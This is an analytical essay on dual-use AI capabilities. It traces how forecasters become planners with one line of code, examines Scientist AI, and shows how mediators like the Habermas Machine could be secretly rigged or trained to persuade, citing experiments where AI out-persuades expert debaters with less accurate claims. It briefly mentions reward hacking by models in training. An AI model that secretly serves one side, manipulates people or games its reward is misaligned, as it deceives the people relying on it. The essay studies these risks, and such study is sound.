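Three projects are old enough for us to see what happened next. OpenAI published WebGPT in December 2021. To get truthful answers to open-ended questions, its team gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only web browser and had it collect references that people could check. The model first learned to imitate people doing the same task. A second model, trained on human comparisons of answers, then picked the best of several attempts. People preferred the selected answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

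When OpenAI announced web browsing for ChatGPT in March 2023, it named WebGPT among the work that had motivated the feature. OpenAI had also released nearly 20,000 of WebGPT's human comparisons, which the volunteer project OpenAssistant used to train its own reward models. A link from WebGPT to the "deep research" agents of 2025, which browse for many minutes and write a report, is plausible but undocumented.

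The same announcement is also good evidence that WebGPT made little difference. It credits similar systems from DeepMind, Google and Meta, and Meta's BlenderBot 2 could search the internet in July 2021, five months before WebGPT appeared. Letting a language model look things up was an obvious idea, and several companies had it at about the same time.

Forecasting researchers are training a more advanced version of this skill. Ye and colleagues' agent decides what to search for, which articles to read and when to run a calculation, and its reward depends on the eventual outcome. They found that it got better at both gathering evidence and turning that evidence into probabilities. The evidence-gathering would be more useful to frontier developers, but they already have strong commercial reasons to train agents that search well.

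### Supervising each step of reasoning

Ought, the nonprofit that built the research assistant Elicit, argued in its April 2022 essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" that developers should check the steps an AI system takes to reach an answer instead of rewarding good results. Ought hoped this would make AI more useful for long-range forecasting, policy decisions and other work where results arrive too late to learn from. It also thought that systems trained only on results would eventually learn to game them.

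In May 2023, OpenAI published "Let's Verify Step by Step". Its researchers collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to maths problems, trained a reward model on them, and used it to choose among many attempted solutions. The reward model picked a correct solution to 78% of a sample of difficult problems and did better than one trained only on final answers. OpenAI released the labels. The paper cites Ought's essay when it discusses safety, so the researchers had read the argument, but we don't know whether they would have done anything differently without it. DeepMind had already compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in a paper published in November 2022, and OpenAI had been training models to check maths solutions since 2021.

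OpenAI hasn't said enough about how it trained the reasoning models it began releasing in 2024 to confirm a link to this work. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model whose training is best documented, is evidence against one. As Agnihotri and Kapoor note, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they were expensive and because the model in training could exploit their mistakes. It rewarded correct final answers instead. If that was enough to produce a strong reasoning model, supervising steps can't have been essential. DeepSeek also got its results with the kind of training Ought had warned against, so Ought's idea had little influence there, good or bad.

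Step supervision may still be useful. Agnihotri and Kapoor also asked their judge to find the first mistake in failed solutions. When the student restarted from just before the flagged step, it solved the problem 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when the flagged step was included. Adding partial credit for correct steps to the answer key gave the best score in the experiment on hard problems (75.7%), though the advantage over the answer key alone was too small to be reliable.

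### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most important of these cases. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted people to judge an AI system's actions by their likely consequences, and he saw RLHF as a basic version that safety researchers could develop into more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

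OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. People disagree about how much of its success came from RLHF and how soon someone else would have used the method.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) argues that RLHF mattered little commercially at the time, because imitating good answers works nearly as well. He attributes ChatGPT's success to its chat format, easy access and the public's surprise at how far language models had come. He also thinks others would have adopted RLHF once it became valuable. His "wild guess" is that all his work at OpenAI, including early language model training, brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

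Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He argued that RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck by giving OpenAI finer control over what the model said, including whether it said anything controversial. He added that before ChatGPT, no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. DeepMind published an RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022, but its senior authors included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF with Christiano at OpenAI. It is therefore hard to find a case of someone inventing RLHF independently.

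For a direct comparison, the commenters looked to two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had learned by imitating highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. Christiano had seen tests that showed a real but modest improvement with RLHF. Others noted that the models might also differ in their underlying training data. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic chatbot of early 2023, as an example of what happens without RLHF. The example relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and the reply was that Microsoft had done the imitation training badly.

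Their estimates were closer than their argument suggests. Christiano thought that OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen. These are informal guesses about the whole product, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect. I find Habryka more convincing on the bottleneck, since a company can't sell a chatbot that insults its customers, and Christiano more convincing that someone would have removed that bottleneck before long.

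Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF did nothing for safety if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most research has its effect by making something happen sooner, and that the harm from this has to be weighed against the benefit. I think he's right, but this means the benefit has to come from the time gained. He concedes that much of the follow-up safety work didn't go well with models the size of GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. Researchers could therefore have waited for RLHF without losing much.

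People who build forecasting pipelines also have to decide whether to publish them. If frontier developers would soon have built a similar pipeline anyway, publishing it does little harm, but it may not do much good either. The case for publishing is strongest when an institution is ready to use the pipeline now and would benefit more than developers from having it months earlier.

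## From predicting outcomes to planning

Someone could use a forecasting system to strengthen a dangerous capability just by connecting it to a program that chooses between actions, without copying its training method or reusing its data. This concern underlies 80,000 Hours' warning that strong forecasting systems might boost AI planning. The profile cites no experiment to support the warning, but the mechanism is simple.

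### A planner in one line

Suppose a forecaster can give P(o | a), the probability of outcome o if someone takes action a, and its user has put a value U(o) on every outcome. A program can then choose an action with one line:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) U(o)

For each action, the program multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. "Argmax" means it returns the action with the highest total.

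Say the health ministry has three options for the winter that cost the same. It values the winter at 100 if hospitals cope, 60 if they cancel operations, and 0 if they turn patients away.

| Option | Hospitals cope | They cancel operations | They turn patients away | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual plan | 50% | 35% | 15% | 71 |
| Vaccinate three weeks earlier | 65% | 25% | 10% | 80 |
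| Keep 500 more beds free | 55% | 40% | 5% | 79 |

The program picks early vaccination because its total, 0.65 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.10 × 0 = 80, is the highest. If a new minister values turning patients away at −100 instead of 0, the totals become 56, 70 and 74, and the program picks the free beds. The forecaster gives the same nine probabilities in both cases. Its users supply the goal, so a forecaster built for a ministry would work just as well for someone with very different aims.

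In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern quotes a definition by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Tools and agents both calculate the best action, but a tool displays it to a person and an agent carries it out. Karnofsky found this reassuring, because programmers can keep the calculation and leave out the execution. But such a small difference also means someone who has the tool needs to add very little to get an agent.

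### What the one line leaves out

The officials in this example wrote the three options themselves. If the ministry could take one of ten measures each week for twenty weeks, it would have 10²⁰ possible plans, far too many to forecast one by one. A planner needs a way to find the few worth considering.

Game-playing programs can do this because the rules specify every legal move and its exact result. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, note that systems which plan with a model of their environment dominate in virtual games, but have generally done less well when they had to learn the model. DeepMind's MuZero is a partial exception. It learned to predict what mattered in Go and chess without access to the rules, and played as well as a program that had them. But it could practise on millions of games, far more than the number of winters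 a ministry could learn from.

But a language model can suggest sensible options, and so can a sufficiently broad forecaster. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks a predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and uses a scaffold to carry out the answers. In this setup, a system that can predict what a skilled strategist would do next is almost equivalent to a skilled strategist. This only works if the forecaster has learned a great deal about how people pursue goals, which a model trained only on flu admissions hasn't.

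A planner also has to know what happens if someone intervenes, which can differ from what usually accompanies an action. Imagine records from 200 hospital winters. Managers mostly kept beds free when they expected a severe season:

| Expected season | Beds kept free | Of these, overwhelmed | Beds not kept free | Of these, overwhelmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
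| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Free beds reduced the risk in both kinds of season. Yet hospitals with free beds were overwhelmed more often overall, because most of them were facing a severe winter. A forecaster that has learned only the bottom row will predict accurately as long as hospital managers behave as before, but a planner that uses those predictions will advise against free beds. If half of future winters are severe and every hospital follows that advice, the risk of being overwhelmed will be 30%, compared with 17.5% if every hospital kept beds free.

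A planner needs to know the probability of an outcome o if someone sets an action a from outside, which statisticians write as P(o | do(a)). Ordinary forecasting practice is poor training for estimating this. If the ministry vaccinates early, nobody observes the same winter without early vaccination, so nobody can score a forecast about it. The training pipelines that turn news into questions reward a model for predicting what happened. A model can learn about cause and effect from randomised trials or textbooks, but a good record on news questions doesn't show that it has learned this.

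Even with the right kind of prediction, a planner tends to choose options that the forecaster has overrated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose 100 plans are all truly worth 70, and the forecaster's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 82.5, because the largest of 100 such errors averages 2.5 standard deviations. The average overestimate is about 4 points with three plans and about 19 with 10,000.

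If the plans are equally good, the ministry is only disappointed. But suppose it also has a familiar plan worth 75, which the forecaster estimates accurately. The program will nearly always choose one of the uncertain plans instead and lose 5 points. A more thorough search makes this worse because it examines more plans that the forecaster might overestimate.

A forecaster can correct for the problem by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average. If plans differ in true value about as much as the estimates err, a plan that looks 12 points better than average should count as 6 points better. Done properly, this correction stops the forecaster from overrating the winning plan on average. It is a form of calibration, so training for calibration could help a planner more than its small effect on exam scores would suggest. But calibration on ordinary questions may not be enough, because a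 search for high scores tends to find the unusual plans that the forecaster is too optimistic about.

### The forecasts that decision makers want

The ministry's official would like to know how bad the winter will be, but a comparison of the options would help most. 80,000 Hours lists modelling the effects of different policies among the benefits of AI forecasting. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note on how governments might manage AI jointly, includes advice on the available policy responses and their effects among the capabilities worth encouraging. Such advice would supply two of the things the one-line planner lacks: a list of candidate actions and a prediction of what follows from each.

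Different kinds of forecast help the ministry and a planner to different degrees:

| Kind of forecast | The ministry's question | When the answer is known | Use to the ministry | Use to a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Will flu admissions in the north pass last year's peak by the end of January? | Within months | Shows how large the problem is | Describes the situation without ranking actions |
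| Conditional on an outside event | Will they pass it if a new strain spreads? | Only if the strain spreads | Helps with contingency plans | Shows what to prepare for |
| Conditional on the ministry's choice | Will they pass it if we vaccinate three weeks earlier? | Only for the option it chooses | Compares the options directly | Supplies the probabilities in the formula |
| Long-range, conditional on its choice | How many people will die waiting for treatment in 2045 if we close two hospitals now? | After decades | Helps with investments that are hard to undo | Supports long-term strategy |

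Builders could limit a product to unconditional questions, but users could easily get around the limit. Forecasting models usually take some background text as input along with the question. A user can state in that text that the ministry has already decided to vaccinate early, ask for an unconditional forecast, and then ask again with a different decision in the text. The limit would also remove much of the tool's value.

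Forecasting errors accumulate over a long plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the forecaster predicts the result of each correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, the whole plan goes as predicted about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 95% accuracy at each step, this rises to about 60%. A modest improvement in forecasting could therefore matter much more for long-range planning, one of the dangerous capabilities, than for a single decision about beds. But real agents can revise their plans after each step, which makes early accuracy less important. Long-range forecasting is also the hardest kind to train, because the outcomes take so long to arrive.

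The most worrying forecaster is one that predicts the effects of its user's own actions, over long periods, on almost any subject, including how other people will respond. A head of government would ask for something close to this. A forecaster with only some of these features is less worrying. A conditional forecaster that covers only flu can't help anyone plan a coup, and a long-range forecast that doesn't depend on the user's actions, such as the number of people over 80 in 2045, gives a planner little beyond what the census office already publishes.

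Forethought recognises a version of this problem. It wants governments to encourage AI for forecasting and policy advice while restricting the most dangerous capabilities, but it warns that third parties might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one, for example through further training. The one-line planner takes even less effort, because it leaves the model unchanged. Forethought still concludes that the benefits could justify a small increase in the risk from dangerous capabilities.

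### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks that a highly capable predictor need not be an agent. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI. In a proposal published that year, he and his colleagues break agency into affordances (the actions a system can take), goal-directedness and intelligence. They argue that a system needs all three to cause the disasters they fear. A Scientist AI would be very intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only give probabilities.

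They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another. A chess program prefers winning. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but it acquires one if its designers count mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs. On this view, whether a system only predicts or also acts as an agent depends largely on what its training rewards.

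*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into two requirements for training. The training data must distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so that the model learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training must also never reward the model for the consequences of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the second requirement with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then makes his forecast accurate by throwing the game. A predictor that learns only from a fixed set of past data gets no reward for making its predictions come true.

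The 2026 paper also contains a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from honest ones. They then show that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

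The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly in practice. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages would have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. They assume independence only as an illustration, but the result is that extreme almost entirely because of this assumption. A predictor with a single flaw, such as underrating the harm that flattery does, could make thousands of these errors together.

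The theorem covers hidden goals inside the predictor, and this scope matters more for planning. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the paper's announcement, says that the result doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the predictor, and that LawZero is now researching agentic extensions. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues had already warned that asking a Scientist AI for action plans could bring back some of the risks of agents. They also explained how to turn it into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question.

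A working Scientist AI would be an excellent component for a planner because it would have the abilities that the one-line planner lacked. Bengio and colleagues want it to predict the effects of interventions, including the release of its own answers. It would average over all plausible explanations of the data instead of relying on one, which should make it less likely to overrate an option. It would also model agents well enough to predict their actions.

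LawZero's safety mechanism shows how close prediction is to planning, because it forecasts the results of two actions and uses the forecasts to choose between them. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability of some harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm) by at least a set amount. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure will produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that revealing this number will lead to harm, and the system gives no answer.

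Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and put any agency the system needs in separate code that people can inspect. This is an advantage over a model with hidden goals, because an auditor can read the system's goal in the code. But it protects society only as long as whoever runs the predictor keeps that code. Someone with a copy of the predictor could replace the two actions with a hundred and the harm with any goal they liked.

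So far, the evidence for Scientist AI is theoretical. The 2026 paper specifies what the method for sorting claims from facts must achieve, but it doesn't provide a finished algorithm and leaves experimental tests to future work. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. This is a relatively safe use of conditional forecasting, since the system only has to judge whether another model's proposed action is harmful.

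### Why tools might turn into agents anyway

Gwern argues that even if a pure predictor is possible, people won't be content with one. His economic argument is that human approval slows decisions down. If a person's checks take up half the time in a trading decision, better software can at most double the speed of the whole process. In advanced chess, where people and programs play as a team, the human partner at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Gwern says, teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes. A ministry that plans hospital beds once a year can wait for an official to read the forecast. The pressure to let the program act is much stronger when the forecast is about a cyberattack in progress.

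He also argues that agents will be better at prediction, because they can choose what data to collect, what to examine closely and how long to think. In experimental design, for example, focusing on the hardest quantities to estimate can be at least 50% more efficient than spreading effort evenly. An agent can also imitate a tool by taking no actions, so the best agent should predict at least as well as the best tool. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument doesn't establish how large the agent's advantage would be.

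Recent forecasting systems partly support him, since Ye and colleagues' agent improved in part by getting better at gathering evidence. But the agent stops once it has given a probability, and searching a news archive is very different from acting on the world. Scientist AI would also allow this kind of limited agency, in the code around the predictor.

Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, with no choice about what to read, and developers later built agents on top of them. This is evidence against Gwern's view, and it suggests that prediction can go very far without agency, as Bengio hopes. But it also makes the spillover problem worse. If prediction supplies most of an agent's competence, better predictors greatly help people who want to build agents, even if the predictors themselves have no goals.

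Starting from a similar idea, the essay *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers whether researchers should speed up agents and slow down non-agentic planning tools. If people improve these tools for years before anyone builds capable agents, the first agents will be able to use all that accumulated ability at once. Agents that arrive earlier would have less to exploit. This argument has lost much of its force now that companies sell agents built on their newest language models. Little unused ability builds up when agents are already available, but those agents can also use better forecasts as soon as someone provides them.

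An agent built on a frontier model already predicts what its actions will do, so a separate forecaster helps only where it predicts better than the agent and the difference changes the decision. In the ministry's original table, early vaccination beats free beds by a single point, so an error that reversed the two would do very little harm. When one option is far better than the rest, even a crude forecast will usually identify it. A ministry or an agent gains most from a better forecaster when its current predictions are badly wrong about what an action causes, and ordinary training on news questions does least to fix that kind of error. A project to predict the effects of interventions across many subjects would help both more.

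## From mediation to persuasion and coercion

The river mediator also makes predictions, but about people. It has to estimate what a farmer believes about summer rainfall, how little water she would settle for, and which wording would make her walk out. The same estimates would help someone who wanted to cheat her.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for AI that helps people and machines cooperate, counts this overlap among the field's main risks. It divides cooperative ability into understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. It defines coercion as getting something from another party through threats or force, and each of the four abilities can serve that purpose. Understanding people reveals their weak points as well as their interests. An agent that has learned to send messages others accept as honest can also get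 them to believe false ones. Knowing how to design fair institutions also helps someone skew them.

### Promises and threats

The overlap is easiest to see with commitment. Suppose two farms pump from the river in a dry summer. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both pump freely, each earns 2. If only one pumps freely, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Whatever its neighbour does, each farm earns more by pumping freely, so both pump freely and each earns 2.

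Now the upstream farm installs a controller that holds back its pump if and only if the downstream farm holds back. The downstream farm can then earn 3 by holding back or 2 by pumping, so it holds back, and both farms are better off.

But the upstream farm could also program the controller to foul the water unless the neighbour pays 4. If the water is fouled, the upstream farm loses 1 and the neighbour loses 5. Without the controller, the neighbour could ignore this threat, because the upstream farm would lose 1 and gain nothing by carrying it out. The controller, however, would carry it out automatically, so the neighbour should pay.

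*Open Problems* suggests that commitments made by several parties together, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments one party can make alone. Here, if the controller accepts only instructions that both farms have signed, they can still agree to hold back, but one farm can't commit to a threat because its neighbour will never sign it. A builder of coordination tools could easily adopt this rule, but it protects only the people who sign. The two farms could still agree to drain the river before it reaches the town below, just as bidders in an auction can agree to keep the price down.

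Despite these risks, *Open Problems* proposes that large, widely shared gains in cooperative ability are good on balance. It argues in part that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as gains in chess skill do when two players train equally hard, while gains in cooperative skill add up. This argument holds only if the targets of coercion improve about as fast as the people coercing them.

### How the Habermas Machine works

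The Habermas Machine is the best-known AI mediator. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024. It works in five steps:

1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model trained for the purpose reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, takes each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
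4. Ordinary software combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that beats every other draft head to head wins. If none does, the rule compares chains of pairwise wins.
5. The participants read the leading statements and criticise them in private. The system then drafts and ranks revised versions, and the participants give their verdict.

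The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. Successful statements included dissenting views while still reflecting the majority position. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

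### A mediator that works for one side

Suppose the river group has two farmers, two anglers and one conservationist. The reward model predicts how strongly each member would agree with each of four drafts, on a scale from 1 to 7. A member will sign a draft if their predicted score for it is 4 or above.

| Draft | Farmers' share of the summer flow | Each farmer | Each angler | Conservationist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
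| A | 20% | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 30% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 40% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 50% | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Under the voting rule, B wins because it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two. If the system secretly worked for the farmers, it would choose C, which gives them the most water of any draft that everyone would sign. As with the ministry's forecaster, changing the goal takes only a few new lines of code, here in the part that picks the winner.

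The Habermas Machine's designers knew that this part could be replaced. An earlier version, built by Michiel Bakker and colleagues in 2022, could rank drafts under several definitions of what is best for a group. When the team secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to reject the result. So people notice when a statement ignores them, but that wouldn't protect the anglers, because C takes their views into account just enough to get their signatures.

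The private conversations make this worse. People tell a mediator things they wouldn't tell the other side, such as the smallest share of water they could live with. Knowing that number would help an opponent in a negotiation more than arguing well would. The anglers therefore need to know who controls the selection rule and who can read what they said.

Bargaining over water is different from changing what someone believes. The Habermas Machine's reward model predicts which statement people will prefer. Researchers have built a reward model that predicts how far a message will shift people's opinions, which is what a persuader would want.

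### Training a model to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final agreement and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

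The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This design is very close to that of the Habermas Machine, except that it predicts persuasion instead of approval, and for one person instead of a group. The researchers also tried training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

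| Change to the model | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, within the noise | +4.9 |
| OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that frontier developers had already trained heavily gained only about 0.6 points on average, so the method mainly helps people who have only small models.

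OpenAI's ordinary post-training of GPT-4o, presumably meant to make it a better assistant, increased its persuasiveness by more than a method designed for persuasion did. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computation would add about 1.6 points.

The experiments are more reassuring about the skill a mediator relies on most, predicting how a particular person will react. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting attitude and a written explanation of it, much like the private opinions that the Habermas Machine reads. Other versions also used age, gender and politics. Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average. Knowing the farmer well apparently does little to help a model change her mind, though it would help someone bargain with her.

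Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence did help, making it 27% more persuasive than telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. But models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The errors seem to be a by-product, because telling a large Llama model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more persuasive.

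### Competition with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved by about 1 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

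The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

The AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation out of a £1 bonus by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The stakes were small, and participants were paid to take part. The effects faded. About ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. At about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect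 on a new donation.

This is a problem for the argument that coercive gains cancel out, at least if we extend it to persuasion. Even world-class debaters couldn't keep up with a system that makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so a citizen can't train hard enough to do it. She might keep up if she had her own AI to check the claims. *Open Problems* also suggests that cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody, may favour cooperation because people can ignore a channel that isn't worth listening to. But they have to notice that it isn't, and in the 2026 experiments, how many of a persuader's claims were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt lied to.

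The results also suggest a precaution for the river mediator. It needs to produce one short statement and some questions, so its builders can cap the length and speed of its messages without making it much less useful. They should also be careful with their records. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their effects to train a persuasion model. A mediation project that records people's opinions before and after each session has very similar data.

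### Asymmetric persuasion

In his Forethought essay, Finnveden proposes comparing how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything. He calls this asymmetric persuasion, and wants the first ability to be high relative to the second. A simple version of the measure would be

A = (shift towards a claim when it is true) − (shift towards a claim when it is false)

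A model that moves people 12 points towards whatever it argues for, true or false, scores 0. One that moves them 10 points towards truths and 3 towards falsehoods scores 7. The second model is less persuasive but would be much safer.

Finnveden cites an early test called "web of lies", in which models seemed significantly better at convincing people of true things than false ones. The 2026 results are less encouraging, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Both findings can be right, because a false answer to a factual question may clash with what people already know, while a false statistic in a long argument about housing policy probably won't.

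The obvious way to try to train for asymmetry is to have a model discuss questions with known answers, reward it when people end up closer to the truth and penalise it when they end up further away. Finnveden suggests a similar test for auditors, who could check whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after talking to an AI about related subjects. In the imitation experiment in the table, accuracy rose while persuasiveness stayed about the same, which offers some hope because it means the two don't always have to trade off.

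A model trained this way would learn a great deal about changing minds, and would mostly learn to use that skill to persuade people of what is true. But Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Honest persuasion trained by reward could easily be only a tendency, which a user might reverse with a prompt or some further training. Many important political questions also have no agreed answer to train on. The river dispute, for example, is partly about how much farming is worth compared with fish.

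Finnveden's other suggestion seems more robust. He wants experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth on questions that are hard to verify, such as arguments broken into steps that a person can spot-check. People could then trust AI claims that come with this support and be more sceptical of claims that don't. Because the asymmetry would come from the audience's habits and tools, it would still help against a persuader whose builder had no interest in honesty. Nobody has shown that it works against a system as fast and fluent as the ones in the 2026 experiments.

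### Can the field steer these abilities?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a $15 million philanthropic commitment, accepts that the skills overlap, so it says it wants to fund "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". This means advancing abilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to dual-use abilities that also help with deception, manipulation or disempowering others.

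Knowing whether a project achieves this requires measurement. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin addressed this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2022 seminar, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*. They argued that the foundation should favour skills that robustly improve welfare over dangerously dual-use ones, and described their work on definition and measurement as early-stage.

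A later definition comes from *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025). It starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's description of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and adds a wide range of other agents. To measure cooperation, it uses only situations in which an agent does well if and only if it takes up chances for mutual gain. This is a sensible test of cooperation, but it can't detect differential progress by itself. An agent that had also become very good at extortion would get the same score, because extortion doesn't improve an agent's score in any of the test situations.

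A measure of differential progress needs tests for deception, manipulation and threats as well as for cooperation. One could then divide the gain on the cooperative tests by the gain on the harmful ones. A project that adds 10 points on the cooperative tests and 2 on the harmful ones would score 5, but so would a project that adds 50 and 10, which would advance the harmful skills more. Anyone using the ratio would also need to set a limit on the harmful gain.

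A member of the foundation's staff responds to this worry in *Cooperative AI*, an introductory post. The staff member found the list of cooperative abilities dangerous at first sight and still thinks they are potentially dangerous, but argues that other people are developing them anyway, so the field should study them as they emerge and promote their beneficial uses.

The persuasion experiments are strong evidence that these abilities are advancing anyway. The systems that beat the debaters were commercial models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which the researchers simply prompted to argue with information. The improvement in GPT-4o came from OpenAI's ordinary training. If every mediation project stopped, AI would probably keep getting more persuasive at about the same rate. There is less such evidence about commitment and threats, which these experiments didn't test.

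The claim that the field can steer them has much less support. In its call for proposals, the foundation still asks researchers to investigate how far beneficial cooperative abilities can be developed separately. Good evidence could come from a matched comparison, like the one forecasting needs, that tested a mediation-trained copy of a model and an ordinary copy on both reaching agreements and manipulating people. If the mediation copy were much better at agreements and no better at manipulation, the reply would look strong, and stronger still if a frontier developer used the results to change how it trains its models. If the mediation copy were better at both, a builder could still defend the river mediator by arguing that its contribution is tiny, but could no longer claim to be steering anything.

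## Use of the tools inside AI research

An AI developer could use a forecaster as an adviser, as the health ministry does. The developer might ask which of forty proposed changes to a training method deserve computing time, or how soon a rival will release its next model. If the answers are good, the developer's next model may arrive sooner, though asking doesn't itself make any model more capable.

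### What better choices are worth

Suppose a developer can afford 100 experiments a month, and 20 of them lead to an improvement. If a forecaster helps it pick experiments that succeed 30% of the time, the developer gets 30 improvements for the same money, or 1.5 times as many.

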